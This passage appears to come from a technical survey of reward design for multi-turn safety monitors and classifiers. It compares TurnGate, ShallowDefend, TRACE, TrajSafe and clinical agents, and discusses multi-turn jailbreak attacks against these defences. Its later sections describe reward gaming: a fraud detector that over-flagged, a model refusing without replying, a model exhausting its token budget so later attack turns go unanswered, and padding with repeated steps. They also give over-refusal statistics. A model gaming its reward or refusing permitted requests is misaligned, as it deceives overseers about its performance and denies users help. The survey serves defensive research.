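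Sampling the alternatives increased training time by only 3% to 5%. When Liao and colleagues also trained the model on those alternatives, the mathematics result rose 4 points to 69.2%, and the increase in training time grew to 25%. This gain is larger than that from any single change to the credit signal, so some of the computation may be better used on more varied samples.

The example's reward table doesn't need this conversion because it scores the decision at each turn rather than the state of the conversation. A judge model might instead rate the whole conversation after every turn. If a leak at turn 2 lowers the safety rating to 0.4 and a correct refusal at turn 3 leaves it there, using the rating as a reward would penalise the refusal for the earlier leak.

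For a safety classifier, the credit for each turn should depend on how much that turn adds to the greatest harm reached so far. TCPO's reference, the best earlier score, is also wrong here because a model can correct a bad answer but can't take back information that a user has already read.

### When a refusal ends the conversation

All of these methods use what happened after a decision, but a refusal may end the conversation. If a deployed classifier refuses at turn 2, the log doesn't show what the user would have asked next. False blocks therefore leave little evidence, whereas a later message can expose a miss by making the harm obvious. Counting every refusal without a complaint as correct would train the classifier to refuse more often.

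Letting some suspicious conversations continue would supply the missing evidence. Suppose 100 conversations look alike at turn 2 and the system randomly allows 10 of them to continue. Those 10 can be used to estimate the share of such users who are harmful, but only roughly. If the true share is 45%, the estimate has a standard error of 16 percentage points. This method also requires accepting that the system will help some attackers.

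The random choice is essential because, as Zhang notes, logged actions can be compared only if each is sometimes taken in the same state and the choice between them doesn't depend on hidden information that also affects the outcome. Otherwise, it may be impossible to tell even whether the credit should be positive or negative.

Zhang's proof of this is easy to adapt to moderation. Suppose harmful and harmless users send the same text in equal numbers, and a moderator who can see their account histories refuses the harmful users and allows the harmless ones. Every conversation earns a reward of 1. If allowing the harmful users would have earned 0 and refusing the harmless ones would still have earned 1, refusing improves the outcome by 0.5 on average. If allowing the harmful users would still have earned 1 and refusing the harmless ones would have earned 0, refusing worsens it by 0.5. The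 logged text, actions and rewards are identical in both cases, so we can't tell which case holds, however much of this data we collect.

### TurnGate

*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by generating the training conversations without a monitor that could interrupt them. The paper's own monitor, TurnGate, reads the conversation and the chat model's proposed response, then passes or blocks the response before the user sees it. A block ends the episode. The aim is to block at the harm-enabling turn, the first turn whose response would complete the information needed to carry out a harmful goal.

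The conversations form the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset (MTID). An automated attacker pursued 400 harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity, adapting its questions to the answers it received. One model marked the turn at which the information became sufficient for the goal, and a second model checked that turn. The same procedure produced conversations from 400 benign requests on similar topics. Each goal or request has 20 conversations, for a total of 8,000 harmful and 8,000 benign. No goal or request appears in both training and testing.

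Each decision earns a reward according to its position relative to the harm-enabling turn:

| Turn | Pass | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Any turn of a benign dialogue | $+u_{\text{ben}}$ | $-c_{\text{fp}}$ |
| Before the harm-enabling turn | $+u_{\text{ben}}$ | $-c_{\text{early}}(1-\phi)$ |
| Harm-enabling turn | $-c_{\text{miss}}$ | $+u_{\text{hit}}$ |

The designer chooses positive values for the rewards $u$ and penalties $c$, and $\phi$ sets how much credit an early block gets for being close to the harm-enabling turn. The label determines the reward for both actions, so the trainer can score a block without knowing what the user would have written next.

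Harmful dialogues in MTID end at the harm-enabling turn, so they don't show what a monitor should do after a miss. The reward rule gives 0 for both passing and blocking after that turn, but a deployed monitor would still need to stop an attacker who asks for more.

Shen and colleagues first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with supervised learning on each turn, weighting examples by the size of their rewards. They then used reinforcement learning on stored conversations, without a critic. They calculated each decision's advantage by adding its normalised reward to the discounted rewards from later turns, and updated the model with PPO-style clipping and a KL penalty.

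The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of benign dialogues left unblocked and a score for harmful dialogues. A block at the harm-enabling turn scores 1 and a miss scores 0. An early block scores its turn number divided by that of the harm-enabling turn, so blocking at turn 1 when turn 2 is the harm-enabling turn scores 0.5.

| Monitor | Benign left alone (%) | Blocked at the right turn (%) | Blocked early (%) | Missed (%) | F1 |
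|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 86.3 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 78.8 | 0.269 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 82.6 | 13.9 | 7.3 | 78.7 | 0.288 |
| Supervised, one label per dialogue | 60.9 | 28.2 | 62.9 | 8.9 | 0.568 |
| Supervised, one label per turn | 93.0 | 16.3 | 9.8 | 73.8 | 0.361 |
| Same, weighted by reward | 84.0 | 34.3 | 27.8 | 37.9 | 0.610 |
| TurnGate | 83.4 | 41.4 | 40.9 | 17.7 | 0.699 |

Reinforcement learning cut misses by 20 percentage points with almost no change on benign dialogues. About two-thirds of the dialogues it stopped missing were blocked early, and only a third were blocked at the right turn. Weighting the supervised examples raised F1 by 0.249, while reinforcement learning raised it by only 0.089. A developer can therefore get much of the benefit of a well-designed reward by using it to weight ordinary labelled examples.

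In live tests, the attacker could change its approach after each block. It succeeded on 26% of goals with one round of attempts and on nearly 68% with five. TurnGate still did better than the other defences tested, but an evaluation that stops at the first block would miss many of the attacker's successes.

### How far rewards need to reach

TurnGate's original training gives each decision credit for all later rewards. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested whether this helps. With $r_j$ as the reward at turn $j$ and $T$ as the last turn, they limited the advantage at turn $i$ to the current reward and at most $K$ later ones:

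$$A_i^{(K)} = \sum_{j=i}^{\min(i+K,\,T)} r_j$$

They trained eight versions on MTID, with $K$ from 0 to 6 and with no limit. Every version used the same Qwen3-4B supervised checkpoint, stored conversations, rewards and optimisation settings, and trained for three epochs. Each monitor could still read the full conversation, so the versions differed only in their training signal.

At TurnGate's usual threshold, which blocks when the predicted probability exceeds 0.5, longer windows generally gave better results. The gap nearly disappeared when Wei and colleagues chose the best threshold for each version on separate validation data. These are the test results:

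| Rewards used | Threshold | Benign left alone (%) | Blocked at the right turn (%) | Blocked early (%) | Missed (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current turn | 0.343 | 76.5 | 40.1 | 38.0 | 21.9 | 0.661 |
| Current and one later turn | 0.401 | 79.6 | 39.3 | 35.5 | 25.3 | 0.660 |
| Current and all later turns | 0.463 | 78.0 | 40.1 | 37.6 | 22.3 | 0.664 |
| Same, usual threshold | 0.500 | 81.8 | 37.7 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 0.644 |

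Across all eight versions with tuned thresholds, F1 ranged only from 0.659 to 0.664. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, and here it measures how well a monitor ranks harm-enabling turns above all others. It was 0.810 with current rewards and 0.809 with all later rewards. Longer windows therefore made the monitor more likely to block but no better at recognising harm-enabling turns.

The reward rule suggests why. Later rewards can teach a weak monitor to compensate for its own future mistakes. Suppose a monitor is at turn 3 of an attack whose harm-enabling turn is turn 4, and it misses such turns 70% of the time. Suppose also that the penalty is 5 for a miss and 0.25 for blocking early at turn 3, and that every other reward or penalty is 1. Passing earns 1 immediately, so a monitor trained only on current rewards learns to pass. When the next turn is included, passing is worth $1 + 0.3 -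 3.5 = -2.2$, so blocking early is better. If the monitor missed only 10% of harm-enabling turns, passing would be worth $1 + 0.9 - 0.5 = 1.4$ and would again be the better choice.

The experiment used a single random seed, so the small differences between windows could easily be noise. The version with all later rewards scored 0.644 at the usual threshold, compared with 0.699 in Shen and colleagues' original experiment, a gap 11 times the full range across the tuned versions. Wei and colleagues didn't tune the threshold of the supervised checkpoint, which scored 0.599, so part of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning may come from the model blocking more readily.

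MTID's conversations are also short. Harm-enabling turns make up 19.27% of the turns in the ranking test. If half the dialogues are harmful and each of those contains one such turn, the average dialogue has about 2.6 turns. Most decisions then have at most one or two later rewards to include, so MTID is a weak test of long reward windows.

The result supports using only the current reward when conversations are short, labels identify the right decision at each turn, and penalties stay fixed. It doesn't extend to training with only a final reward, where a window of $K=0$ would leave every decision except the last without a signal. Later rewards also matter more when penalties compound. At turn 2 of the example, the difference between Paths B and A is 3 points with the current reward alone, 4 with one later reward included, and 5 with all later rewards included.

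## Experiments with per-turn and final-turn rewards

Per-turn rewards require a label or score for every turn, while a final-turn reward requires only one judgement per conversation. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the extra labelling is worthwhile, partly because researchers use "per-turn reward" to mean different things.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) gave agents extra credit for informative questions and got better results on one task than with a final reward alone. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SHALLOWDEFEND* for rewarding only the last turn. *TRACE* describes a method that scores every turn separately. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) score the conversation as a whole.

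| System | What the reward covers | Can decisions change later user messages in training? | Closest test of per-turn credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical agents, Murphy and Saenz | Whole conversation, plus credit for informative questions | Yes, each question reveals a finding | Training with and without the credit |
| ShallowDefend, Ma and colleagues | Last turn | No, the messages are scripted | Spreading the final outcome over all turns |
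| *TRACE* | Each turn separately | No, each turn is a separate example | Training with and without the reward stage |
| TrajSafe, Guo and colleagues | Whole conversation | Yes, a simulated user responds | Branching conversations or independent ones |

TrajSafe is a separate monitor. ShallowDefend and TRACE instead train the chat model itself to write a safety decision before it replies.

### Credit for informative questions

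At each turn, Murphy and Saenz's agents either ask about one finding in a simulated patient, such as whether a blood test is abnormal, or commit to an action, such as emergency treatment, which ends the episode. TurnGate, a safety classifier, faces a similar choice, since passing a response brings more evidence and blocking ends the conversation. In both cases the true state is hidden, and stopping too early means acting on too little evidence.

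The comparison is limited because a clinical agent chooses what to find out next and receives a small fixed penalty for it, while a classifier has to wait for whatever the user writes. If the user is harmful, waiting can lead to serious damage.

The final reward is the value $U$ of the chosen action for that patient, minus 0.03 for each of the $n$ questions. The other version adds credit for reducing entropy $H$, a measure of uncertainty about the patient's hidden condition:

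$$R_{\text{train}} = U - 0.03\,n + \lambda \sum_t (H_{t-1} - H_t)$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ here scales the credit and is unrelated to the $\lambda$ in generalized advantage estimation. The terms in the sum telescope, so the total credit is $\lambda(H_0 - H_{\text{end}})$. The starting uncertainty $H_0$ is the same for every attempt at a case, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. Only the remaining term, $-\lambda H_{\text{end}}$, affects training, and it penalizes the agent for being uncertain when it acts.

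GRPO gives every token in a conversation the same advantage, so a pointless question in an otherwise informative conversation gets as much credit as the useful ones. Murphy and Saenz test a more informative score for the whole conversation, although they call this reward dense. They don't test whether giving different turns different credit helps.

The main task was diagnosing chest and abdominal complaints, with 18 possible findings and 5 possible actions. The model was MedGemma, a 4-billion-parameter medical language model, and each GRPO group contained eight conversations. Murphy and Saenz evaluated every version on 60 new cases using only the original final reward. They sampled 12 attempts per case and counted a case as solvable if at least one attempt's reward was within 0.03 of the best possible policy's reward. The middle two rows are averages over three training seeds.

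| Training | Average reward | Average reward, high-risk cases | Moderate-risk cases solvable (%) | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26 | 2.5 |
| Final reward only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 38 | 1.8 |
| Final reward plus credit | 0.313 | 0.157 | 67 | 2.1 |
| Separate updates for asking and acting | 0.304 | 0.158 | 74 | 5.0 |

When trained on the final reward alone, the agent raised its average reward partly by asking fewer questions. On one high-risk abdominal case, it most often asked a single question and admitted the patient, for a reward of 0.17. The best policy asked four questions and chose emergency treatment, for a reward of 0.83.

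The credit improved the average reward by 0.028, only about 1.3 times the standard error across seeds. The gain on the 35 moderate-risk cases is more convincing, at about 2.4 times its standard error, although each method had only three seeds. Solving a case in one of 12 attempts is also a much weaker standard than solving it reliably in use.

The test set contained only two high-risk cases, too few to support a conclusion. The untrained model could solve one of them. It kept that ability in all three runs with the credit but lost it in one of the three runs without the credit. Average reward on the two cases was no higher with the credit than before training, so at best the credit prevented a decline.

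The last row of the table comes closer to separating credit by turn. The trainer updates the model's questions based on how well the answers reveal the patient's condition, and its final action based on that action's value. The trained model asked 5.0 questions per case, compared with 3.9 for the best policy. An earlier checkpoint did better on both high-risk cases, but Murphy and Saenz picked it using the test cases, and the advantage had disappeared by the end of training. The experiment was also run only once.

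### Too much credit for asking

The size of the credit matters because it can exceed the penalty for asking a question even when the answer won't change the decision. In a second task, choosing a dose of blood thinner, a useful question typically reduced entropy by about 0.33, so the credit for asking one was about $0.33\lambda$, compared with a penalty of 0.03.

| $\lambda$ | Credit for a typical useful question | Questions per case | Average reward |
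|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.40 | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 0.010 | 1.24 | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 2.67 | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | 0.066 | 4.10 | −0.091 |

The best policy asks about 2.8 questions. When $\lambda$ was 0.1, the credit for a question roughly canceled the penalty for asking it, and the agent asked close to that number. At 0.2, the credit for a typical question was more than twice the penalty, and the agent asked far too many.

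With a credit of 0.1, the model asked the right number of questions, but its average reward was lower than with no credit and lower than the untrained model's −0.022. Asking the right number of questions evidently didn't lead to better decisions. The best policy beats acting immediately by only 0.075, so there was little to gain on this task, and each setting had only one training run. Still, the result is a good reason to judge a process reward by the final decisions rather than by whether the process looks more careful.

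Adding credit also did not preserve careful behaviour that the model had already learned. Murphy and Saenz began with supervised training on a third task, reviewing prescription refill requests. The supervised agent asked 2.8 questions per case and averaged 0.195 on the seven high-risk cases. GRPO with the final reward reduced these figures to 1.3 and 0.032, and adding the credit gave 1.6 and 0.043. Average reward over all cases rose in both versions, so a developer who looked only at that average would have missed the decline on high-risk cases.

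The same $\lambda$ of 0.2 produced too many questions about blood thinners and too few about refills, which is a problem for per-turn credit. A classifier's designer would also be unable to calculate the entropy exactly, because nobody knows the true probability that a real user is harmful. Murphy and Saenz could do so only because they had written the simulator.

### Rewarding only the last turn

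Ma and colleagues note that many multi-turn attacks begin with innocuous messages and make the harmful request at the end. They argue that the easy early turns would dominate a per-turn reward and teach the model to defend only when defending is easy.

The chat model assesses the user's intent at every turn, writes "comply" or "refuse", and then replies. The rule-based reward is 1 if the last turn's decision matches the conversation's known type and is followed by a reply, and 0 otherwise. Only the text of the last turn contributes to the gradient. No annotator has to label individual turns, because the researchers know which conversations they built from harmful requests.

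The training data contained equal numbers of harmful and benign conversations, with attacks generated by five methods. Ma and colleagues sampled each conversation 16 times for GRPO to make each group more likely to contain both decisions. A second version replaced the rule with a judge model and allowed a third decision, redirecting the user to something safer.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Safety is the share of attacks that the model handled safely, averaged over five test sets. The second column covers the hardest of these, a set of human-written attacks. XSTest and XSB contain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so a lower refusal rate is better.

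| Training | Safety (%) | Safety on attacks written by people (%) | XSTest refused (%) | XSB refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9 | 38.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Decision prompt only | 66.3 | 44.3 | 8.0 | 33.8 |
| Rule-based reward | 90.4 | 58.5 | 20.4 | 54.4 |
| Judge reward | 92.9 | 71.1 | 21.6 | 50.0 |
| X-Boundary | 86.3 | 52.0 | 16.8 | 50.3 |

X-Boundary, the strongest competing method on this model, changes how the model internally represents harmful and harmless text. With the same training data, the final-turn reward improved average safety by about 4 points over X-Boundary but led to slightly more unnecessary refusals.

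On Qwen3-8B, the rule-based reward raised average safety from 46.1% in the untrained model to 93.4%, but it also made the model refuse more often. Refusals of harmless requests in XSB rose from 15.6% to 56.8%, and refusals on XSTest doubled. Ma and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as modest, which seems too generous.

The attacks in these tests also follow fixed scripts, so the results don't show how well the model would resist an attacker who rephrases after a refusal. Even with fixed scripts, 41.5% of the human-written attacks succeeded against the Llama model trained with the rule.

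The explicit decision may matter more than the timing of the reward. When Ma and colleagues removed the decision line from the judge version, safety fell more than after any other change they tried. On attacks written by people, the model became less safe than the untrained model. Training only the text up to and including the decision kept the model robust, but it refused unnecessarily somewhat more often.

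### The share of easy turns

To illustrate the argument about easy turns, suppose that every conversation in a training set has five turns, half of the conversations are attacks, and only the last turn of an attack is harmful. The model should then refuse on one turn in ten. A model that always complies earns 90% of the available reward if every turn counts equally, but only 50% if only the last turn counts.

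Training won't necessarily settle on always complying, even though that policy scores high, because the gradient $q(1-q)$ is small when $q$, the probability of the correct decision, is close to 1. This example has nine benign turns for every harmful one. If the model gets each benign turn right 99% of the time, their gradients add up to about 0.09. A harmful turn that the model refuses half of the time has a gradient of 0.25, so it has more influence than all nine benign turns together.

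The balance reverses when the model almost never refuses the attack. When its chance of refusing is 1%, the harmful turn's gradient is 0.0099, and the nine benign turns outweigh it nine to one. The argument for a final-turn reward is therefore strongest for attacks that the model confidently misses. Such attacks were not typical for Ma and colleagues, whose Llama model already handled 66.3% of attacks safely with the decision prompt alone.

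Rewarding only the last turn is one way to correct the imbalance. A trainer could instead sample harmful turns more often or weight their rewards more heavily, while still teaching the model to answer the benign turns that precede an attack. Leaving those benign turns out may contribute to the unnecessary refusals. In deployment, nobody tells the model which turn is last, so behavior learned on final turns can affect every reply.

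### Labels for individual turns

Ma and colleagues tested a per-turn reward on the Llama model by distributing the conversation's final outcome across its turns. Safety fell, and unnecessary refusals dropped to the lowest level among the changes they tested. They conclude that this signal pushes the model toward indiscriminate compliance. They report the scores only in a bar chart.

The experiment shows that spreading the reward for one outcome over several turns can hurt, but it provides little evidence about rewards based on a correct label for each turn. The attacker's messages were fixed, so complying with a harmless opening barely affected whether the model refused the last request, and the credit for that opening was mostly noise.

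When only the whole conversation has a label, it makes more sense to reward just the last turn than to copy the label to every turn. In the five-turn example, copying would wrongly label four of the five turns in every attack as "refuse". If harmful and benign conversations open in similar ways, half of these openings would be labeled "refuse" with nothing in the text to distinguish them from the rest. Under the reward table in the running example, a classifier refuses whenever the probability of a "refuse" label exceeds 0.4, so it would learn to refuse all of these openings.

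*TRACE* instead uses labels at every turn. Its dataset starts from 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 that were sensitive but harmless. Each turn becomes a separate training example containing the text up to that point. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each example with signs of manipulation, a risk score from 1 to 5 and the right action. Scores of 1 and 2 mean allow, 3 means answer cautiously, and 4 and 5 mean decline.

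The reward for a turn has three parts:

$$R = 0.3\,R_{\text{score}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{cue}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{con}}$$

$R_{\text{score}}$ is 1 for the correct risk score, −0.2 for a score one point too high, −0.4 for one point too low and −1 for anything further off. $R_{\text{cue}}$ rewards the model for naming the labelled signs of manipulation and penalises it for missing or inventing any. $R_{\text{con}}$ measures consistency. Most of it comes from a judge model that checks whether the reply suits the labelled action, and the rest depends on whether the model's stated action matches its own risk score.

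The risk score's penalty for underestimating danger does little to encourage caution. After weighting, a score one point too low is penalized only 0.06 more than a score one point too high, even though the low score can change the action from declining to answering cautiously. Most of the incentive to avoid misses therefore has to come from the judge's assessment of the reply.

The *TRACE* training procedure subtracts the group mean from each part separately, with the aim of keeping different combinations of rewards distinct. However, it omits the division by the standard deviation, and without that step the separation has no effect:

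$$\sum_k w_k\big(R_k - \bar R_k\big) = \sum_k w_k R_k - \overline{\sum_k w_k R_k}$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary weighted total minus its group mean, so any benefit must come from the reward's content and from preserving the sizes of the penalties by leaving out the division.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on 120 harmful goals. The last column is the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that the model answered fully, averaged over two test sets.

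| Training | Attack success, seven methods (%) | Attack success, two methods absent from training (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 64.6 | 93.0 |
| Supervised only | 29.0 | 32.1 | 90.1 |
| Supervised, then per-turn reward | 14.5 | 19.6 | 93.3 |

Supervised training on the turn labels produced about three-quarters of the total reduction in attack success. The reward stage then halved the remaining successes and restored the rate at which the model answered harmless requests. This comparison tests the reward stage as a whole, so it doesn't show which part of the reward helped. The reward stage also trained on the sensitive but harmless conversations, which may explain much of the recovery in the last column.

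TRACE's behaviour doesn't fit the prediction that easy early turns make a model complacent. During attacks, the trained model allowed 97% of first turns and declined 76% of seventh turns. Some attack methods stop once they succeed, so the seventh turns come disproportionately from conversations the model had resisted, but the shift is still very large.

Both projects started from the same Llama model and tested it on XSTest. TRACE's model fully answered 93.6% of the benchmark's harmless requests after training, up from 92.8%, while ShallowDefend's refusals doubled. Different training data could explain this difference. Still, Ma and colleagues also saw fewer unnecessary refusals when they spread the reward over all turns, so training on harmless early turns may well make a model less likely to refuse.

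A classifier trained on one model's per-turn labels will probably learn some of that model's mistakes. Ma and colleagues compared six automated judges on finished conversations and found only moderate agreement about which attacks had succeeded, and judging an unfinished conversation is harder.

### When decisions change later messages

Training ShallowDefend and TRACE did not require tracing the long-term consequences of each decision, because the user's next message was the same whatever the model decided. TurnGate's reward-window experiments also used stored conversations, and including later rewards barely changed its accuracy once each version had a tuned threshold.

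Guo and colleagues trained TrajSafe, a 3-billion-parameter monitor, in conversations where its decisions affect what happens next. TrajSafe reads each user message before the chat model answers. It can stay silent or tell the chat model, for example, to ask about the user's purpose, leave out certain details, steer toward a safer goal or refuse. A simulated user then reads the reply and continues the conversation. Training updates only the monitor, not the chat model or the simulated user.

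The reward covers the whole conversation:

$$R = 0.5\,(1-h) + 0.5\,s$$

Here $h$ is a guard model's rating of harm, from 0 to 1, and $s$ depends on how often the monitor intervened. In a malicious conversation, $s$ is 0 for no interventions and 1 for one or two, and falls by 0.3 for each further one. In a benign conversation, $s$ is 1 for no interventions and at most 0.3 otherwise. These are the rewards for five-turn conversations with invented harm ratings:

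| Conversation | Interventions | Harm rating | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Malicious | 2 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Malicious | 5 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Malicious, but the chat model refuses unaided | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Benign | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Benign | 1 | 0 | 0.62 |

Suppose one intervention would lower the harm rating of a malicious conversation from 0.9 to 0.1. Intervening then gains 0.9 points if the user is malicious and loses 0.38 if the user is benign, so it raises the expected reward when the probability of malice exceeds about 0.30. If the chat model would have refused anyway, the threshold rises only to 0.43. The reward therefore encourages unnecessary interventions, which seems a flaw when the chat model already refuses well.

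The intervention score $s$ counts interventions regardless of when they happen, so intervening at turns 1 and 2 earns the same $s$ as intervening at turns 4 and 5. Timing matters only through its effect on harm. The monitor has to learn which turn matters by comparing whole conversations.

Guo and colleagues made this comparison more informative by branching. At each turn, the trainer samples two interventions from the same history and continues the conversation from both, keeping at most 16 branches. As with replaying a conversation from an intermediate turn, a difference in reward between two branches can't come from the history they share.

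The paper's ablation compares branching with standard GRPO. The table shows the percentage of 132 malicious scenarios in which the chat model gave a harmful answer.

| Monitor | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | GPT-5-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 14.4 |
| Supervised only | 40.9 | 5.3 |
| GRPO with independent conversations | 20.5 | 3.0 |
| GRPO with branching | 9.9 | 0.8 |

On the Llama model, branching reduced the number of harmful conversations from 27 to 13. On GPT-5-mini, the number fell from 4 to 1, but these counts are too small to establish a difference. The Llama result is the best evidence in the four studies that locating credit more precisely can help, and branching required no labels for individual turns.

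The ablation changes more than one thing, because branching also affects which conversations the monitor is trained on. Its results cover only harm, so they don't show whether the version without branching refused fewer benign requests. With the full method, the Llama model's unnecessary refusals rose from 8.9% to 11.6%. That increase is small compared with ShallowDefend's, although the two methods were tested on different requests.

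No comparison varies the reward, so it is unclear how much of TrajSafe's performance comes from its limit on interventions, or whether correct labels for each turn would have worked better. In one five-turn example, a parent asked about monitoring a teenager's phone. The monitor intervened on the two turns that requested covert surveillance and did not intervene on the three about ordinary parental controls. This suggests that a whole-conversation reward can produce well-timed decisions, but Guo and colleagues chose the example to illustrate the method.

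These results differ partly because of how early decisions affect later turns. A reward for the current turn is enough when messages are fixed and every label is correct, but it misses part of the value of an early question that reveals a user's purpose or redirects the conversation. TrajSafe's training captures that value only to the extent that the simulated user behaves like a real one. An attacker who lies about their purpose could make early questions much less useful than they appeared in training.

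## How trained classifiers have gamed their rewards

Reward gaming, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, means earning a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. A classifier can do this even when its labels are correct and its simulated users behave realistically. The simulated bicycle that rode in circles to collect a bonus gamed its reward, and so would a safety classifier that refused everything because misses carried a large penalty.

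### Gaming and honest error

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave a formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. It compares two rewards. The true reward expresses what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the one the trainer uses. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

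where $J$ is the expected return. Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like progress during training but makes the classifier worse.

Suppose a designer believes that the penalty for a miss should be 2 points but sets it at 10 in training to be safe. If half of the turns are harmful, refusing everything then earns more training reward than the reasonably good classifier from the earlier comparison of miss penalties, even though that classifier earns more of the true reward, which uses the 2-point penalty.

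Skalse and colleagues proved that when a policy can take any action with any probability, some change of policy raises the return under one reward and lowers it under another, unless one of the rewards is constant or both rank every policy the same way. Limiting the classifier to a few policies can prevent this. For example, the fixed and compounding penalties both rank Path A below Path B and Path B below Path C, so a classifier limited to those three paths couldn't game either penalty at the expense of the other. But a real classifier also has to decide doubtful turns, where the two penalties lead to different decisions because compounding lowers the threshold for refusing after a miss.

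The theorem shows that gaming is possible, but training may never find the policies on which the two rewards disagree.

An ordinary error lowers both rewards. A classifier that allows a well-disguised attack loses reward, and further training pushes it toward refusing such attacks. A gamed decision, which doesn't require any intent from the model, earns a high reward, so training reinforces it and the problem doesn't show up in the reward curve. Wrong labels are an intermediate case, because a classifier that reproduces an annotator's mistake earns full reward for a wrong verdict.

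### A fraud detector that flagged too much

Chakravyuh, a project from a 2026 hackathon, simulates fraud on UPI, India's instant-payment system. According to the project's page, *Multi-Agent UPI Fraud Arena* (2026), one of its five agents, the Analyzer, flags scams. The developers trained the Analyzer, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with GRPO on a reward with eight weighted parts.

The first version caught 100% of scams and flagged 36% of benign scenarios. The developers concluded that it had gamed the reward and trained a second version, which they report caught 99.3% of scams and flagged 6.7% of benign scenarios. They credit the retraining but don't explain on the page what changed in the reward. Visitors can score the same output under the old and new reward profiles, so the weights probably changed. A reward that overvalues detection would lead a classifier to catch every scam but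 raise many false alarms, as the first version did.

These figures are self-reported and come from a test set of 175 scenarios. Judging from the percentages, about 145 were scams and only 30 were benign, and the second version missed one scam and raised two false alarms. Two false alarms in 30 scenarios are consistent with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 1% to 22%. The improvement over the first version is more certain, because that version would have raised about 11 false alarms on the same 30 scenarios.

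According to *Error analysis*, a script in the project's code, the second evaluation saved only totals, so the developers couldn't check which benign scenarios the Analyzer had flagged or why. They planned to rerun the test, look for causes such as a reliance on urgent wording, and expand the benign set to more than 150 examples.

A higher flagging threshold might have fixed much of the problem without retraining. If the first version scored scams higher than benign messages, it had learned to recognise fraud but flagged too readily. If many benign messages scored as high as scams, it had learned something less useful from the reward. Testing both versions at several thresholds would show which was true.

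### Explanations that contradict the verdict

The guard model in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* labels a request and explains the label. The original reward measured how many keywords the output shared with a reference answer. A model could label a request harmful, describe it as harmless in the explanation, and still score well.

If the reference explanation is "This request seeks access to a partner's private messages without consent," the sentence "This request never seeks access to a partner's private messages without consent" contains every word of it but means the opposite.

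An accuracy score based only on labels would not detect a contradiction between the label and the explanation, because the label can still be correct. Finding it requires comparing the two. The contradiction also does more harm here than in an ordinary guard model, because the chat model receives the explanation as advice before answering.

The developers replaced keyword overlap with the judge model described earlier, which rewards an output only if it passes all three checks. The last check compares the explanation with both the label and a reference explanation written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. A smaller model filtered out inconsistent references and people checked a sample, but any remaining mistakes in the references can still affect the reward.

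The all-or-nothing rule prevents one part of the output from compensating for another. A correct label with a contradictory explanation earns 0, whereas it would earn 0.5 if the label and the explanation were each worth half a point. But the rule also means that fewer outputs earn any reward. If a model has an independent 50% chance of passing each of three checks, only one output in eight earns a reward, and about a third of GRPO groups of eight contain no success.

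The model's near-perfect training rewards on familiar harmless requests were a sign of overfitting, not reward gaming, so the fix was more varied data rather than a new reward.

### Refusing without replying

The rule-based reward that Ma and colleagues used for ShallowDefend is based on the decision in the last turn, "comply" or "refuse", and doesn't assess the quality of the reply that follows. They point out that without a further condition, a model could earn the reward on attacks by writing "refuse" and never answering. It might also deliberate until it ran out of tokens. They describe these as possibilities, not as behavior they observed. To prevent them, they set the reward to 0 whenever the reply is empty.

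This condition is weak, since a one-word reply would satisfy it. Ma and colleagues argue that the reward doesn't need to check the reply's content because the model writes the reply after making the decision and tends to follow that decision. When they forced the untrained model to choose "refuse", its reply was safe every time. However, training on a reward that ignores the reply's content could make the model less likely to write replies that follow its decisions.

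Their test results are better evidence. The judges rated only the reply, so they would have caught a harmful answer after the word "refuse". A useless answer after "comply" would pass a safety test, but it should lower scores on MT-Bench, which rates the quality of conversations from 1 to 10. The Llama model scored 5.61 with the decision prompt alone and 5.86 after training with the simpler rule, which shows no sign of this kind of gaming. With the judge reward, which was based on the replies, its score fell from 5.81 to 5.21.

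Ma and colleagues report that the model learned a second loophole. When one token budget covered the whole conversation, the model used it up on long replies to easy early turns and left the later, harder turns unfinished or unanswered. Leaving an attack unanswered can earn a reward if the judge looks only for harmful content, because an empty reply contains none.

With a budget of 4,000 tokens and five turns, for example, four replies of 1,000 tokens would leave nothing for the last turn. Ma and colleagues prevented this by limiting the length of each reply separately. A limit of 800 tokens per turn would leave 800 for the last turn, however long the earlier replies were. They also updated the model only on the text of the last turn, which should help because training then no longer directly reinforces long early replies.

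### Repeated and empty steps

The clearest evidence that models game per-step rewards comes from mathematical reasoning. Researchers train a process reward model to judge each step of a solution, then use its scores as rewards for another model. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that models learned to repeat correct but unnecessary steps.

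Adding up the step scores rewards longer solutions. If each correct step earns 0.9, a five-step solution earns 4.5. Restating the first line 20 more times raises the total to 22.5, so a final reward of 1 for the right answer hardly matters.

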